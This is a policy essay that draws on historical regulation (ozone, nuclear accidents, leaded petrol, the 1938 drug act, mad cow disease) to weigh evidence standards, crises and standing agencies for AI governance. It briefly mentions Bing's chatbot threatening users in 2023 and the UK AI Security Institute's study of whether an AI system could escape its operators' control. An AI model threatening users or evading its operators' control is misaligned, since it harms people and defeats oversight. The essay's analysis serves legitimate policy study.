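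Four of the 88 cases met the test for a false alarm: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and measures that reduced one risk but created another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed harms, and that fear of them is misplaced.

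An article from Cambridge Network objects to excluding alarms that led to no regulation. Excluding them makes sense if the only question is whether precaution leads governments to regulate too much, but it leaves out the claim, based on a 1998 study of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. No government restricted the vaccine because of that claim, and they were right not to. Many parents refused it anyway, and measles returned in several countries, so a false alarm can do serious harm without any regulation.

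The standard of proof also makes it hard for any warning to qualify as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". It is almost impossible to prove a warning false if almost nothing can be shown to be safe. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones among the uncertain cases. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer, so the number of false alarms identified depends partly on the date of the count.

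Warnings about real dangers can also be exaggerated. Critics dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the official assessment they cite found no known damage to most forest ecosystems. Their classification is fair under their definition, which depends only on whether a danger existed, but an official deciding how much to spend also needs to know how large the danger is.

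For these reasons, four in 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. Of the cases that Hansen and Tickner judged plainly real or plainly false, about one in eight was false. That isn't the rate either, because neither these cases nor the agency's missed harms are a random sample.

The European Environment Agency has a better argument that doesn't depend on counting. A government can lift a restriction once research clears the product, but it may be unable to undo the damage if it waits and the danger proves real. The argument is sound where harm is irreversible and officials do lift restrictions, though they can be slow to do so. Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from the late 1970s until 2000. Acting can also cause irreversible harm. In 1976, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them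 died as a result.

### When a call for more evidence serves delay

Tobacco companies deliberately promoted doubt about the harms of smoking. In 1954, three years after researchers identified the link between smoking and lung cancer, American manufacturers set up a committee to fund research and told the public that the question was open. In 1969, an executive at one of the companies wrote, "Doubt is our product". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped with its campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

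Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for evidence could also delay action on AI. They compare a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill for its emphasis on hypothetical risks. Their main argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided, so a government that waits for evidence will keep missing certain harms. They don't claim that everyone who asks for it is acting in bad faith.

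They give several reasons for this. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics who have taken their money. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and it is easier to test whether a chatbot insults people than to find out how it changes a society over ten years. This last reason applies especially to slow and diffuse harms.

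Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because duties to register large systems, assess risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, only the European Union, out of seven jurisdictions, had enacted a duty to report incidents.

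The comparison with tobacco is weaker than the rest of the argument. By 1965 the tobacco industry was denying existing evidence, including very large studies of smokers, whereas there is little evidence for some AI harms. Honest sceptics can also use the same words as paid ones, and economists who asked for evidence of mass technological unemployment in 1964 were right to ask.

Some critics of early AI regulation emphasise the drawbacks of acting on weak evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers, calls for a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. Casper and colleagues criticise five of the seventeen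 for not disclosing their links to companies. The two sides' policy views are closer than this dispute suggests, since neither wants a sweeping ban based on thin evidence and both want more monitoring.

The cost of process rules is still disputed. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary registration "practically negligible" and note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what they propose, but they offer no estimate for smaller companies. Paperwork can also falsely reassure people, as the 1931 asbestos rules probably did while almost nobody enforced them.

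Officials can partly tell honest doubt from manufactured doubt by checking whether those who demand evidence let others collect it. Funding research is not enough to show good faith, because the tobacco companies did that too. Turner Brothers paid for Doll's study and then tried to stop him publishing it, and Selikoff could not get the company records he needed. A duty to keep records and open them to outsiders would have removed both obstacles. The cancers would still have taken 20 years to appear, but the counting of cases would have started earlier.

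## Comparing crises: ozone, nuclear accidents and climate

Governments sometimes act without a visible crisis and sometimes fail to act after a severe one, as the histories of the ozone layer, three reactor accidents and climate change show. Other cases suggest that slow harms need a crisis before governments will act. For example, the British government carried out the asbestos recommendations of 1979 only after a television film about a dying woman. Single counterexamples are enough to show that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is much harder to determine how much a crisis raises the chance that governments act.

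### Ozone policy before the hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had measured any such loss. Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that even when treaty talks began, twelve years after the proposal, 30 years of measurements showed no significant thinning over the middle latitudes.

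The United States acted anyway. In August 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm. By 1978 it had banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential spray cans, products worth 3 billion dollars. Several other countries followed. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, reports that American manufacturers quickly found replacements, and that the American ban alone levelled off world emissions for a few years. These binding rules against a slow, diffuse harm came about four years after the warning and without any crisis, which shows that a crisis is not necessary, at least for a national rule that costs industry little.

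The early success weakened the case for further action. CFC use seemed to be declining, and Militello writes that even the existing national bans came to look like overreactions, much as Li and Zhou's model would predict. But industry also used CFCs for cooling, cleaning and insulation, and world consumption was rising again by the early 1980s.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held a conference on the ozone layer in 1977 and kept governments talking afterwards, although France, Italy and Britain, all large producers, opposed international limits. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention. It provided for research and monitoring, but IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that it contained no controls. A resolution adopted at the same meeting allowed UNEP to start negotiating a protocol that would include them, according to EARTH Magazine's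 *Benchmarks*.

Two months later, on 16 May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. People often get this order wrong. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, though governments agreed the convention before the scientists published their discovery.

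### What the hole changed

Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol opened in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community (the count given in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*) signed the treaty. It committed industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

Many accounts, including IISD's, say that the ozone hole spurred governments on. But Benedick recalls that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the talks, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. Militello, who relies heavily on Benedick's book, calls the hole's effect on the negotiations negligible.

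*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023) argues that the ozone hole mattered even though the negotiators officially ignored it. From late 1985 NASA released coloured satellite maps that presented what had been a local measurement as a hole the size of a continent, and Western newspapers and television stations showed them. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed the pictures to delegates. One delegate later compared this to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it.

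Both sides rely partly on participants' memories, and Benedick had some reason to present the treaty as foresight. The article can't show how much the pictures influenced anyone. But the ozone hole can't explain the American ban, the Vienna Convention or the decision to negotiate a protocol, because all three came first. It might explain why governments agreed to halve CFCs instead of settling for a freeze.

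Several other things changed between 1985 and 1987. An assessment by about 150 scientists, begun in 1984, gave the negotiators a shared set of facts. In September 1986 an alliance of some 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives most of the credit for the treaty to a network of scientists and officials who influenced the American government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Falkner (2005) emphasises companies that favoured regulation. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there was only one treaty and so much changed in the two years before it.

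Proof came only after the treaty was signed, when an international panel concluded in March 1988 that CFCs were responsible for the hole and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia. Governments then tightened the treaty quickly. According to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*, 93 nations agreed in June 1990 to ban most of the chemicals by the end of the century, and in November 1992 governments brought the deadline for CFCs forward to January 1996. The hole probably influenced these decisions more than it influenced the original treaty, since by then people knew what had caused it.

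The ozone hole also gave a very late warning. Benedick writes that chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and then ozone suddenly collapsed. By the late 1980s the chlorine level was about 3 and rising, and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. A government that waited for visible damage would have learned of the danger only after a long period of harm had become unavoidable.

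The Antarctic measurements nearly stopped in 1985 when the British government, which still opposed strong controls, ended its funding for the mission, for political reasons according to Benedick. The American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead, because its members wanted to settle the question one way or the other. Judged by whether doubters let others collect evidence, the American companies acted better here than the British government.

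### Three reactor accidents

The nuclear accidents are easier to compare with each other, because they involved similar technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed throughout.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released too little radioactive material to cause measurable harm, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission investigated, and the American regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. By December the industry had created its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Governments abroad studied the accident but negotiated no treaty. The IAEA revised its voluntary standards and, from 1982, sent experts to review plants when governments invited them.

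AI Impacts notes that, before the accident, American safety rules were already getting stricter and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors, so the accident's effect is easy to overstate.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive dust spread across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties, one on early notice of accidents and the other on helping countries deal with them. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met to draft them from 21 July to 15 August. Governments adopted both treaties at a special session in late September and opened them for signature on 26 September, five months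 after the explosion. The notification treaty was in force by 27 October, according to IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The agency's existence almost certainly saved time. It had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers in the same building and had written guidelines on both subjects in 1983 and 1984. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. Soviet experts came to Vienna in August to explain the accident.

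The treaties were also easy to accept. They required governments to warn others and established how to ask for help, but didn't require anyone to make a reactor safer. A binding convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994 and left each country to write and enforce its own standards.

The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed for cooling. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA had decades more experience by then. Yet IAEA members adopted only a non-binding action plan. A visible crisis is therefore not enough to produce a binding international rule, even when the cause is clear and a capable organisation already exists.

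Harm across borders seems to explain the pattern well. Three Mile Island caused almost none, Chernobyl caused a great deal, and most of the radioactive material released from Fukushima blew out over the Pacific. Soviet silence after Chernobyl delayed precautions in neighbouring countries, which gave them a direct grievance and made a duty to warn an obvious remedy.

But governments had already adopted the easy remedies in the 1986 treaties. By 2011 they already had to report accidents, so the main remaining step was to agree on stricter rules for reactors, which would have cost the owners a lot of money. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to do this, but in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Fukushima differed from Chernobyl both in how far the harm spread and in how much the next treaty would have cost, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered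 more.

National responses don't follow cross-border harm. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany suffered no measurable harm from the accident but decided to close all its reactors. It already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the accident revived a policy that many Germans had wanted for years. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, but it also means the accident may have changed only the timing of the phase-out.

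### Climate change: many warnings and many disasters

American presidents have heard about global warming from their own scientific advisers since 1965. In 1979 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The warning reached the public during a severe drought in 1988. On 23 June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the warming was not a chance variation, and newspapers put his testimony on their front pages.

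The first international response was fairly quick. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later that year to assess the science, and adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992, less than four years after the hearing. The Vienna Convention had come almost eleven years after the ozone warning.

Like the Vienna Convention, the climate treaty set no binding limits. It asked rich countries to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. Binding limits took more than five years to follow, compared with two and a half for ozone. They came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which bound only the richer countries and which the United States never ratified. In 2024 the world emitted over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

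Disasters since then have not closed the gap. AI Impacts finds mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more concerned about climate change, and the evidence that it changes policy is even less clear. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career trying to get the public and businesses to care about climate change, says that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistan floods of 2022 led to change in proportion to the problem. This is an experienced person's impression, not a measurement, and it can't rule out that many disasters together have slowly shifted opinion.

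A flood is likely to have less effect on policy than a reactor accident. Floods happened before anyone burned coal, and climate change mostly alters how often they happen and how severe they are. Governments can also respond by building levees or paying relief, both of which help people sooner than cutting emissions. The country that suffers may also have little power over the cause. Pakistan emits less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, so even ending all its emissions would barely change its own risk of flooding.

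Benedick partly blames campaigners. During the ozone talks, he insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science. He says some environmental groups did exaggerate after the hot summer of 1988, which provoked affected industries, and that the public lost interest when the predicted disasters did not arrive soon. His contrast favors his own delegation and omits how much more the fossil fuel industry had to lose than CFC makers did. Exaggeration may have made things worse, but climate policy would have met fierce opposition even without it.

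### Cheap substitutes or few actors

The evidence is mixed for the popular explanation that ozone and climate turned out differently because CFCs were easy to replace. In its simplest version, DuPont supported a treaty because it had profitable substitutes ready. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* reports that the large chemical companies had not worked out exact replacements in 1977 and had made only a little progress by the mid-1980s, and that the biggest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months before the signing. That opposition is compatible with Benedick's report that industry accepted controls in September 1986, since a company can accept a limit on growth while opposing deep cuts. In 1987, DuPont still told Congress that there was no imminent crisis, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

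Much of the search for substitutes came after the treaty. Benedick says its targets were beyond the best technology of the time, and that companies raced to find alternatives once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for substitutes. Dialogue Earth gives more weight to technical progress that began in the 1970s, but it also quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the question a chicken-and-egg situation. Companies would not invest in substitutes without regulation, and many officials would not regulate without substitutes. The spray-can ban may have helped by showing that replacing CFCs could be cheap.

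The other common explanation is the number of actors. A few chemical companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs, whereas *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that climate change has billions of emitters. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts the producers of CFCs but the users of fossil fuels. Billions of people also used refrigerators and spray cans, but governments dealt with CFCs at the factory and did not need to regulate each user. They could in principle limit coal and oil at the mine and the well, where there are far fewer actors, but the owners include powerful governments with no cheap way to replace the income.

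Ozone-depleting chemicals had fewer producers and cheaper substitutes than greenhouse gases have, so comparing ozone with climate can't separate the two explanations. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is a better test. The same treaty covered it and only a handful of companies made it, but strawberry and tomato growers had no equally cheap alternative. American growers got exemptions and kept using it for years after the 2005 deadline. Solar power is a second test, because countries built far more of it as it became much cheaper, even though the number of emitters had not fallen. Both cases suggest that the cost of substitutes matters more than the number of actors, though methyl bromide is a single chemical and government subsidies helped make solar power cheap.

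*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI could be easier to govern than the climate, because only a handful of companies and perhaps two dozen states matter for now. But it also says that AI's large expected benefits make restraint much harder to argue for. If the prospect of giving up those benefits affects policy more than the number of companies and states does, having few companies will help less than the essay suggests.

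### Five conditions and very few cases

An essay from The Option Space proposes five conditions for a crisis to lead to an international agreement: an established body has the expertise and standing to draft a treaty, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a workable solution is available. According to the essay, crises caused by AI will probably meet few of these conditions, so it recommends building institutions before one occurs.

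The table rates five cases on these conditions. Several of the ratings are debatable.

| Case | Drafting body | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned governments | Solution available | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding treaties |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes, but late | Partly | Binding limits |
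| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Climate, 1992 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | No | Treaty without binding limits |

Governments can act before the cause of a problem is clear. They signed the Montreal Protocol six months before the panel confirmed what was destroying the ozone. In 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement while still disagreeing about where Covid-19 came from, though the dispute made cooperation harder.

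Every case had a drafting body, so the table can't show whether a treaty needs one. The evidence for that condition comes from 1986, when the IAEA's staff and earlier guidelines sped up the drafting. Harm crossed borders in both cases that produced binding duties, but it also did in the climate case, which produced none.

Whether governments' interests were aligned matches the outcome in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because we usually infer that their interests were aligned from the fact that they signed an agreement. As with Kingdon's theory, a fair test would have to judge this before the outcome was known, perhaps from what each country's industry stood to lose.

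The table has only five cases, but five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, so many different theories could fit the cases. The cases are also well-documented ones that people in AI governance often mention, which makes them a reasonable starting point but not a random sample. To its credit, the essay includes failures as well as successes and is presented as a rough map, not a predictive model.

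These cases show that governments sometimes act without a crisis and sometimes fail to act after one. They also make it plausible that preparation and cheap remedies help. But an official can't use them to estimate how much a crisis would raise the chance of a binding rule, or to decide which of the five conditions to work on first.

### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

Even when a crisis produces rules, they may have little to do with its cause. In the mid-1990s British people began to die of a brain disease caught from cattle fed on the remains of other animals. AI Impacts lists the disease among the events behind Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, although the crops had nothing to do with the disease. In many European countries opposition to genetic modification rose by ten percentage points or more between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets removed the products, and several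 governments banned them. A plausible explanation is that people had stopped trusting officials who told them their food was safe. But AI Impacts lists the same results for the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, so its account doesn't show how much of the change came from either event.

Germany's response to Fukushima is a more disputed example. German plants faced no comparable risk from a tsunami, and the country was still burning coal when it closed its last reactors in April 2023. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mainly through air pollution. Supporters of the closure reply that a severe accident could have other causes and that Germany still has no permanent place to put its nuclear waste.

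When a policy window opens, lawmakers tend to favour whichever proposal is ready, which may have been written for a different danger. Sometimes the proposal does fit the crisis. After an untested medicine poisoned more than a hundred Americans in 1937, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

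## Standing agencies: when an existing body makes the difference

Within nine months of the 1937 poisonings, American law required proof that new drugs were safe. Congress could move that fast because it already had a food and drug bill to which it could add the requirement. It had the bill because officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had helped write it in 1933.

A standing agency is a public body that already has a mandate, staff and data when a warning or crisis comes. It can measure a slow harm, have a proposal ready for when politicians want one, keep staff working on the problem between crises after the newspapers have lost interest, and enforce rules. Few agencies do all four well. The FDA of the 1930s had good chemists and a good draft proposal, but weak powers.

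### The bill that waited five years

Harvey Wiley, the chemist often called the father of the first federal food and drug law of 1906, expected enforcement to be easy. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) says he planned to have government chemists find bad products and explain the problem to the makers, who would then change their practices, but many did not. The government could punish a false medical claim only by showing that it was also fraudulent, and a jury acquitted the producer of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it instead of insulin.

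The FDA had complained about the law for years, but successive governments ignored it. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, a new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, asked the agency's chief what was wrong with the law and got presidential approval for a new one. Drafting began in late March, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June. Cavers, one of the outside lawyers who advised the FDA's staff, recalls in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the ideas came mainly from the staff, who knew from experience where the old law failed.

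The bill then stalled. The industries it affected sold about 10 billion dollars' worth of goods a year, and nearly every congressional district had a business that stood to lose. Newspapers feared for their advertising revenue and hardly mentioned the bill. In five years the *New York Times* put it on the front page once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Roosevelt approved of the bill but gave other laws priority. Cavers admits that the drafters also made a mistake by introducing the bill without first showing a draft to the companies, which created lasting suspicion.

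The law forbade the FDA to spend public money on lobbying Congress, so its staff put together an exhibit of useless or dangerous products that they couldn't remove from sale. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". National women's organisations kept campaigning for the bill, while some liberal groups gave up on it as too weak. The bill did get weaker; in 1935, for example, the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once.

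An agency that already handles a problem can have a reason to keep other agencies out of it. One of the bill's most effective opponents was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising. The bill would have given the FDA control over advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. The FTC had fewer scientists than the FDA, and the worst it could usually do to a dishonest advertiser was order him to stop. In June 1936 Copeland offered a compromise that gave the FDA control only over advertisements that affected health, and the House rejected it by 190 votes to 70. The majority leader, Sam Rayburn, said that in his 23 years in Congress nobody had lobbied harder on any bill than the FTC had on this one.

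### What the poisonings changed

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug, dissolved in poisonous diethylene glycol. The company's pharmacist had checked only its appearance, flavour and smell. Cavers puts the deaths at 73 or more, while FDA now puts them at 107. The company first telegraphed druggists and doctors to ask for the product back without saying that it could kill, and FDA had to insist on a second, stronger message. The agency sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered almost the entire stock. Its only legal ground for doing so was that an "elixir" has to contain alcohol and this one did not.

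The episode seems to closely fit the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public, and the public pushes politicians to regulate. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes the idea that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals as a commonplace among scholars, and uses the 1938 Act to examine the narrative. The claim that a tragedy can decide whether a law passes needs separate evidence from the claim that it can decide what the law says.

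Accounts differ on whether the deaths were needed to pass the law. According to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the disaster led Congress to pass the bill. Cavers thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, because companies feared losing their customers' trust if they defeated it outright. Junod doubts that it would have passed without public support. The voting record doesn't settle the matter, because the Senate had passed a version in March 1937, before anyone died, but a version the House passed in 1936 had not become law.

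The effect on the content is clearer. None of the earlier bills would reliably have prevented the deaths, because they let the FDA act against a dangerous drug only once it was on sale. Within months Copeland introduced a bill to keep new drugs off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture had found them "not unsafe". A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill. The proposal had been pending for four years without such a clause, but the people who had worked on it knew how to add one.

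The deaths had much less effect on the other disputes. In March 1938 Congress left advertising with the FTC. In June the House approved a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation for the whole country. Apple growers had pushed for it because they feared limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit. Negotiators from the two houses softened the clause before Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

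### Leaded petrol before and after the Environmental Protection Agency

In the 1920s no federal body was responsible for lead in the air. The Public Health Service left the question to industry. The Bureau of Mines tested exhaust fumes on animals, but General Motors paid for the work. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that the Bureau had to submit drafts for "comments, criticism and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and that Bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson refused to join the study because he thought an unbiased study was urgently needed, and the Bureau soon ended his long-standing contract.

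The Bureau published its reassuring results the day after the fifth refinery worker died in 1924. Several experts, including the Surgeon General, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. A standing agency had measured the harm, but under conditions that made the results almost worthless.

Enforcement was just as weak. Lewis credits the Surgeon General with suspending sales in 1925, but in The Nation's chronology, Ethyl chose to withdraw the fuel until the government had held its conference. If The Nation is right, the strongest restriction of the decade was a company's own decision. After the panel reported in 1926, no federal office was responsible for monitoring whether lead was building up in the population.

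President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in December 1970, and the Clean Air Act of the same month let it regulate fuel additives. The agency's first such rule, in January 1973, was based on damage to cars. EBSCO's *Leaded gasoline ban* explains that leaded petrol damaged the emission controls that new cars needed. Car makers, including General Motors, therefore wanted unleaded fuel, although refiners and the makers of the additive still stood to lose. New cars would probably have switched to unleaded petrol even without a health agency, but the health rule that the EPA announced in November 1973 also reduced the lead burned by older cars.

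That rule set a limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon, but EPA let refiners average this over all their petrol, leaded and unleaded. A refiner whose output was half unleaded could put 1 gram in each gallon of leaded petrol, and one whose output was three-quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams, about as much as before the rule. The amount allowed in leaded petrol would have risen as drivers replaced their old cars with ones that used unleaded. In 1982 EPA ended this kind of averaging and set a limit of 1.1 grams for each gallon of leaded petrol.

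In February 1985 EPA economists completed a long analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985). A month later the agency announced that it would cut lead in gasoline by about 90 per cent, to 0.5 grams that July and 0.1 grams in January 1986. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Richard Wilson, 1985) reports that EPA experts predicted the new limit would spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone. The agency announced the final step in January 1996.

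These corrections came without a disaster to prompt them, from people whose job was to notice when an old rule was no longer doing enough. This is perhaps the best evidence for making an agency responsible for a problem between crises. But an agency built around one harm can overlook problems its rules may cause elsewhere. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that EPA had not specifically examined how the 1986 limit would affect farm machinery.

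### What the blood tests added

From February 1976 to February 1980, a national health survey measured lead in the blood of Americans aged six months to 74 years. CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that the average fell by 36.7 per cent, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre. It fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. The analysts found that season, sampling locations, income, laboratory error and chance could not explain the fall. Over the same four years, refiners used less and less lead in petrol.

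The survey gave officials an estimate of how much lead ordinary people carried and evidence that the amount dropped quickly when petrol contained less, both of which they had lacked. The survey came too late to be a warning, since Clark and Henderson had given theirs half a century earlier, and it cannot explain the rules of 1973. Bellinger and Bellinger attribute the slow response to childhood lead poisoning partly to confusion about what blood level was normal and to the novelty of the idea that a child without symptoms could be ill. They also point out that the victims mostly came from poor families with little political influence. A survey of the whole population made it much harder to treat lead as a problem of a few neglected homes.

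The figures mattered most when the rules came under attack. Early in 1982 EPA considered relaxing the limits as part of the Reagan administration's effort to reduce regulation, but it tightened them instead. When refiners sued, a federal appeals court held in 1983 that the link between petrol and blood lead, together with the health evidence, would have justified banning lead from petrol altogether.

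Two quantities falling together over four years doesn't prove that one caused the other, and food companies were also using less lead in their cans. But CDC found that petrol was the source that had changed most visibly. By 1991 the average had fallen to 2.8 micrograms, which CDC attributed mainly to the removal of lead from petrol and other sources.

A repeated survey begun in 1926 could have recorded the rise in the same way, if the chemistry of the time was accurate enough. Officials could then have tested Henderson's prediction within a few years without banning anything.

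### Mad cow disease and the ministry with two jobs

When its vets identified mad cow disease in November 1986, Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had nearly everything a standing agency needs, including laboratories, field staff and legal powers. The response was fast compared with those to asbestos or lead. Within about a year, the ministry's epidemiologist had traced the likely cause to feed made from the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed for cattle and sheep in July 1988, and banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food in November 1989.

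But the ministry was responsible for farming's prosperity as well as food safety. In early 1987 it restricted what its vets could tell outsiders about the disease. Until 1990 it paid farmers only half the value of a cow confirmed to be infected, which gave them a reason to send animals that might be infected to market. In May 1990 the minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Enforcement was poor too. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the feed ban caught the disease, and inspectors in 1995 found slaughterhouses that were not removing all the banned organs. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle, and that disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

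One possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribes, because officials depend on companies for information, may hope to work for them later, and hear from them far more often than from the public. The Bureau of Mines, which let Ethyl approve its drafts, fits this description well. Conflicting duties are a different problem, in which the government itself tells the same officials to protect an industry and to protect people from it. Suppose an honest official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that beef is dangerous. A public warning might be worthwhile for consumers but would certainly hurt farmers, and he is responsible for both.

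Public access to drafts, or rules on officials' later employment, can limit capture but would leave conflicting duties in place. The usual remedy for conflicting duties is to split the agency, as Britain did in 2000 when it gave food safety to a new Food Standards Agency.

Whether the ministry's double role caused the failure is disputed. A chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume blames the double role, but the public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, found that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers. In its view, officials had reassured people too much because they feared an irrational panic. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials who work with farmers every day may see public alarm as the greater danger without taking anyone's side. A separate agency might also have misjudged the risk, because sheep had had a similar disease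 for centuries without any sign that people caught it from them.

Another remedy is to separate the people who measure a risk from those who decide what to do about it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the regulation of chemicals and radiation, traces this idea to a 1983 report by the National Academy of Sciences. The separation was meant to keep officials from adjusting their estimates to suit a policy and then presenting the policy as science. But a later government can undo it. The essay describes a recent memo in which the EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using a programme that had assessed the dangers of chemicals for nearly forty years, and gave the job to the agency's policy offices.

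### What the British and American AI institutes can do

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests advanced AI systems and studies how people could misuse them for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and crime. It also studies whether a system could escape its operators' control. As of late 2026, no law gives it powers over companies, so it depends on them for access to their systems and cannot stop a release.

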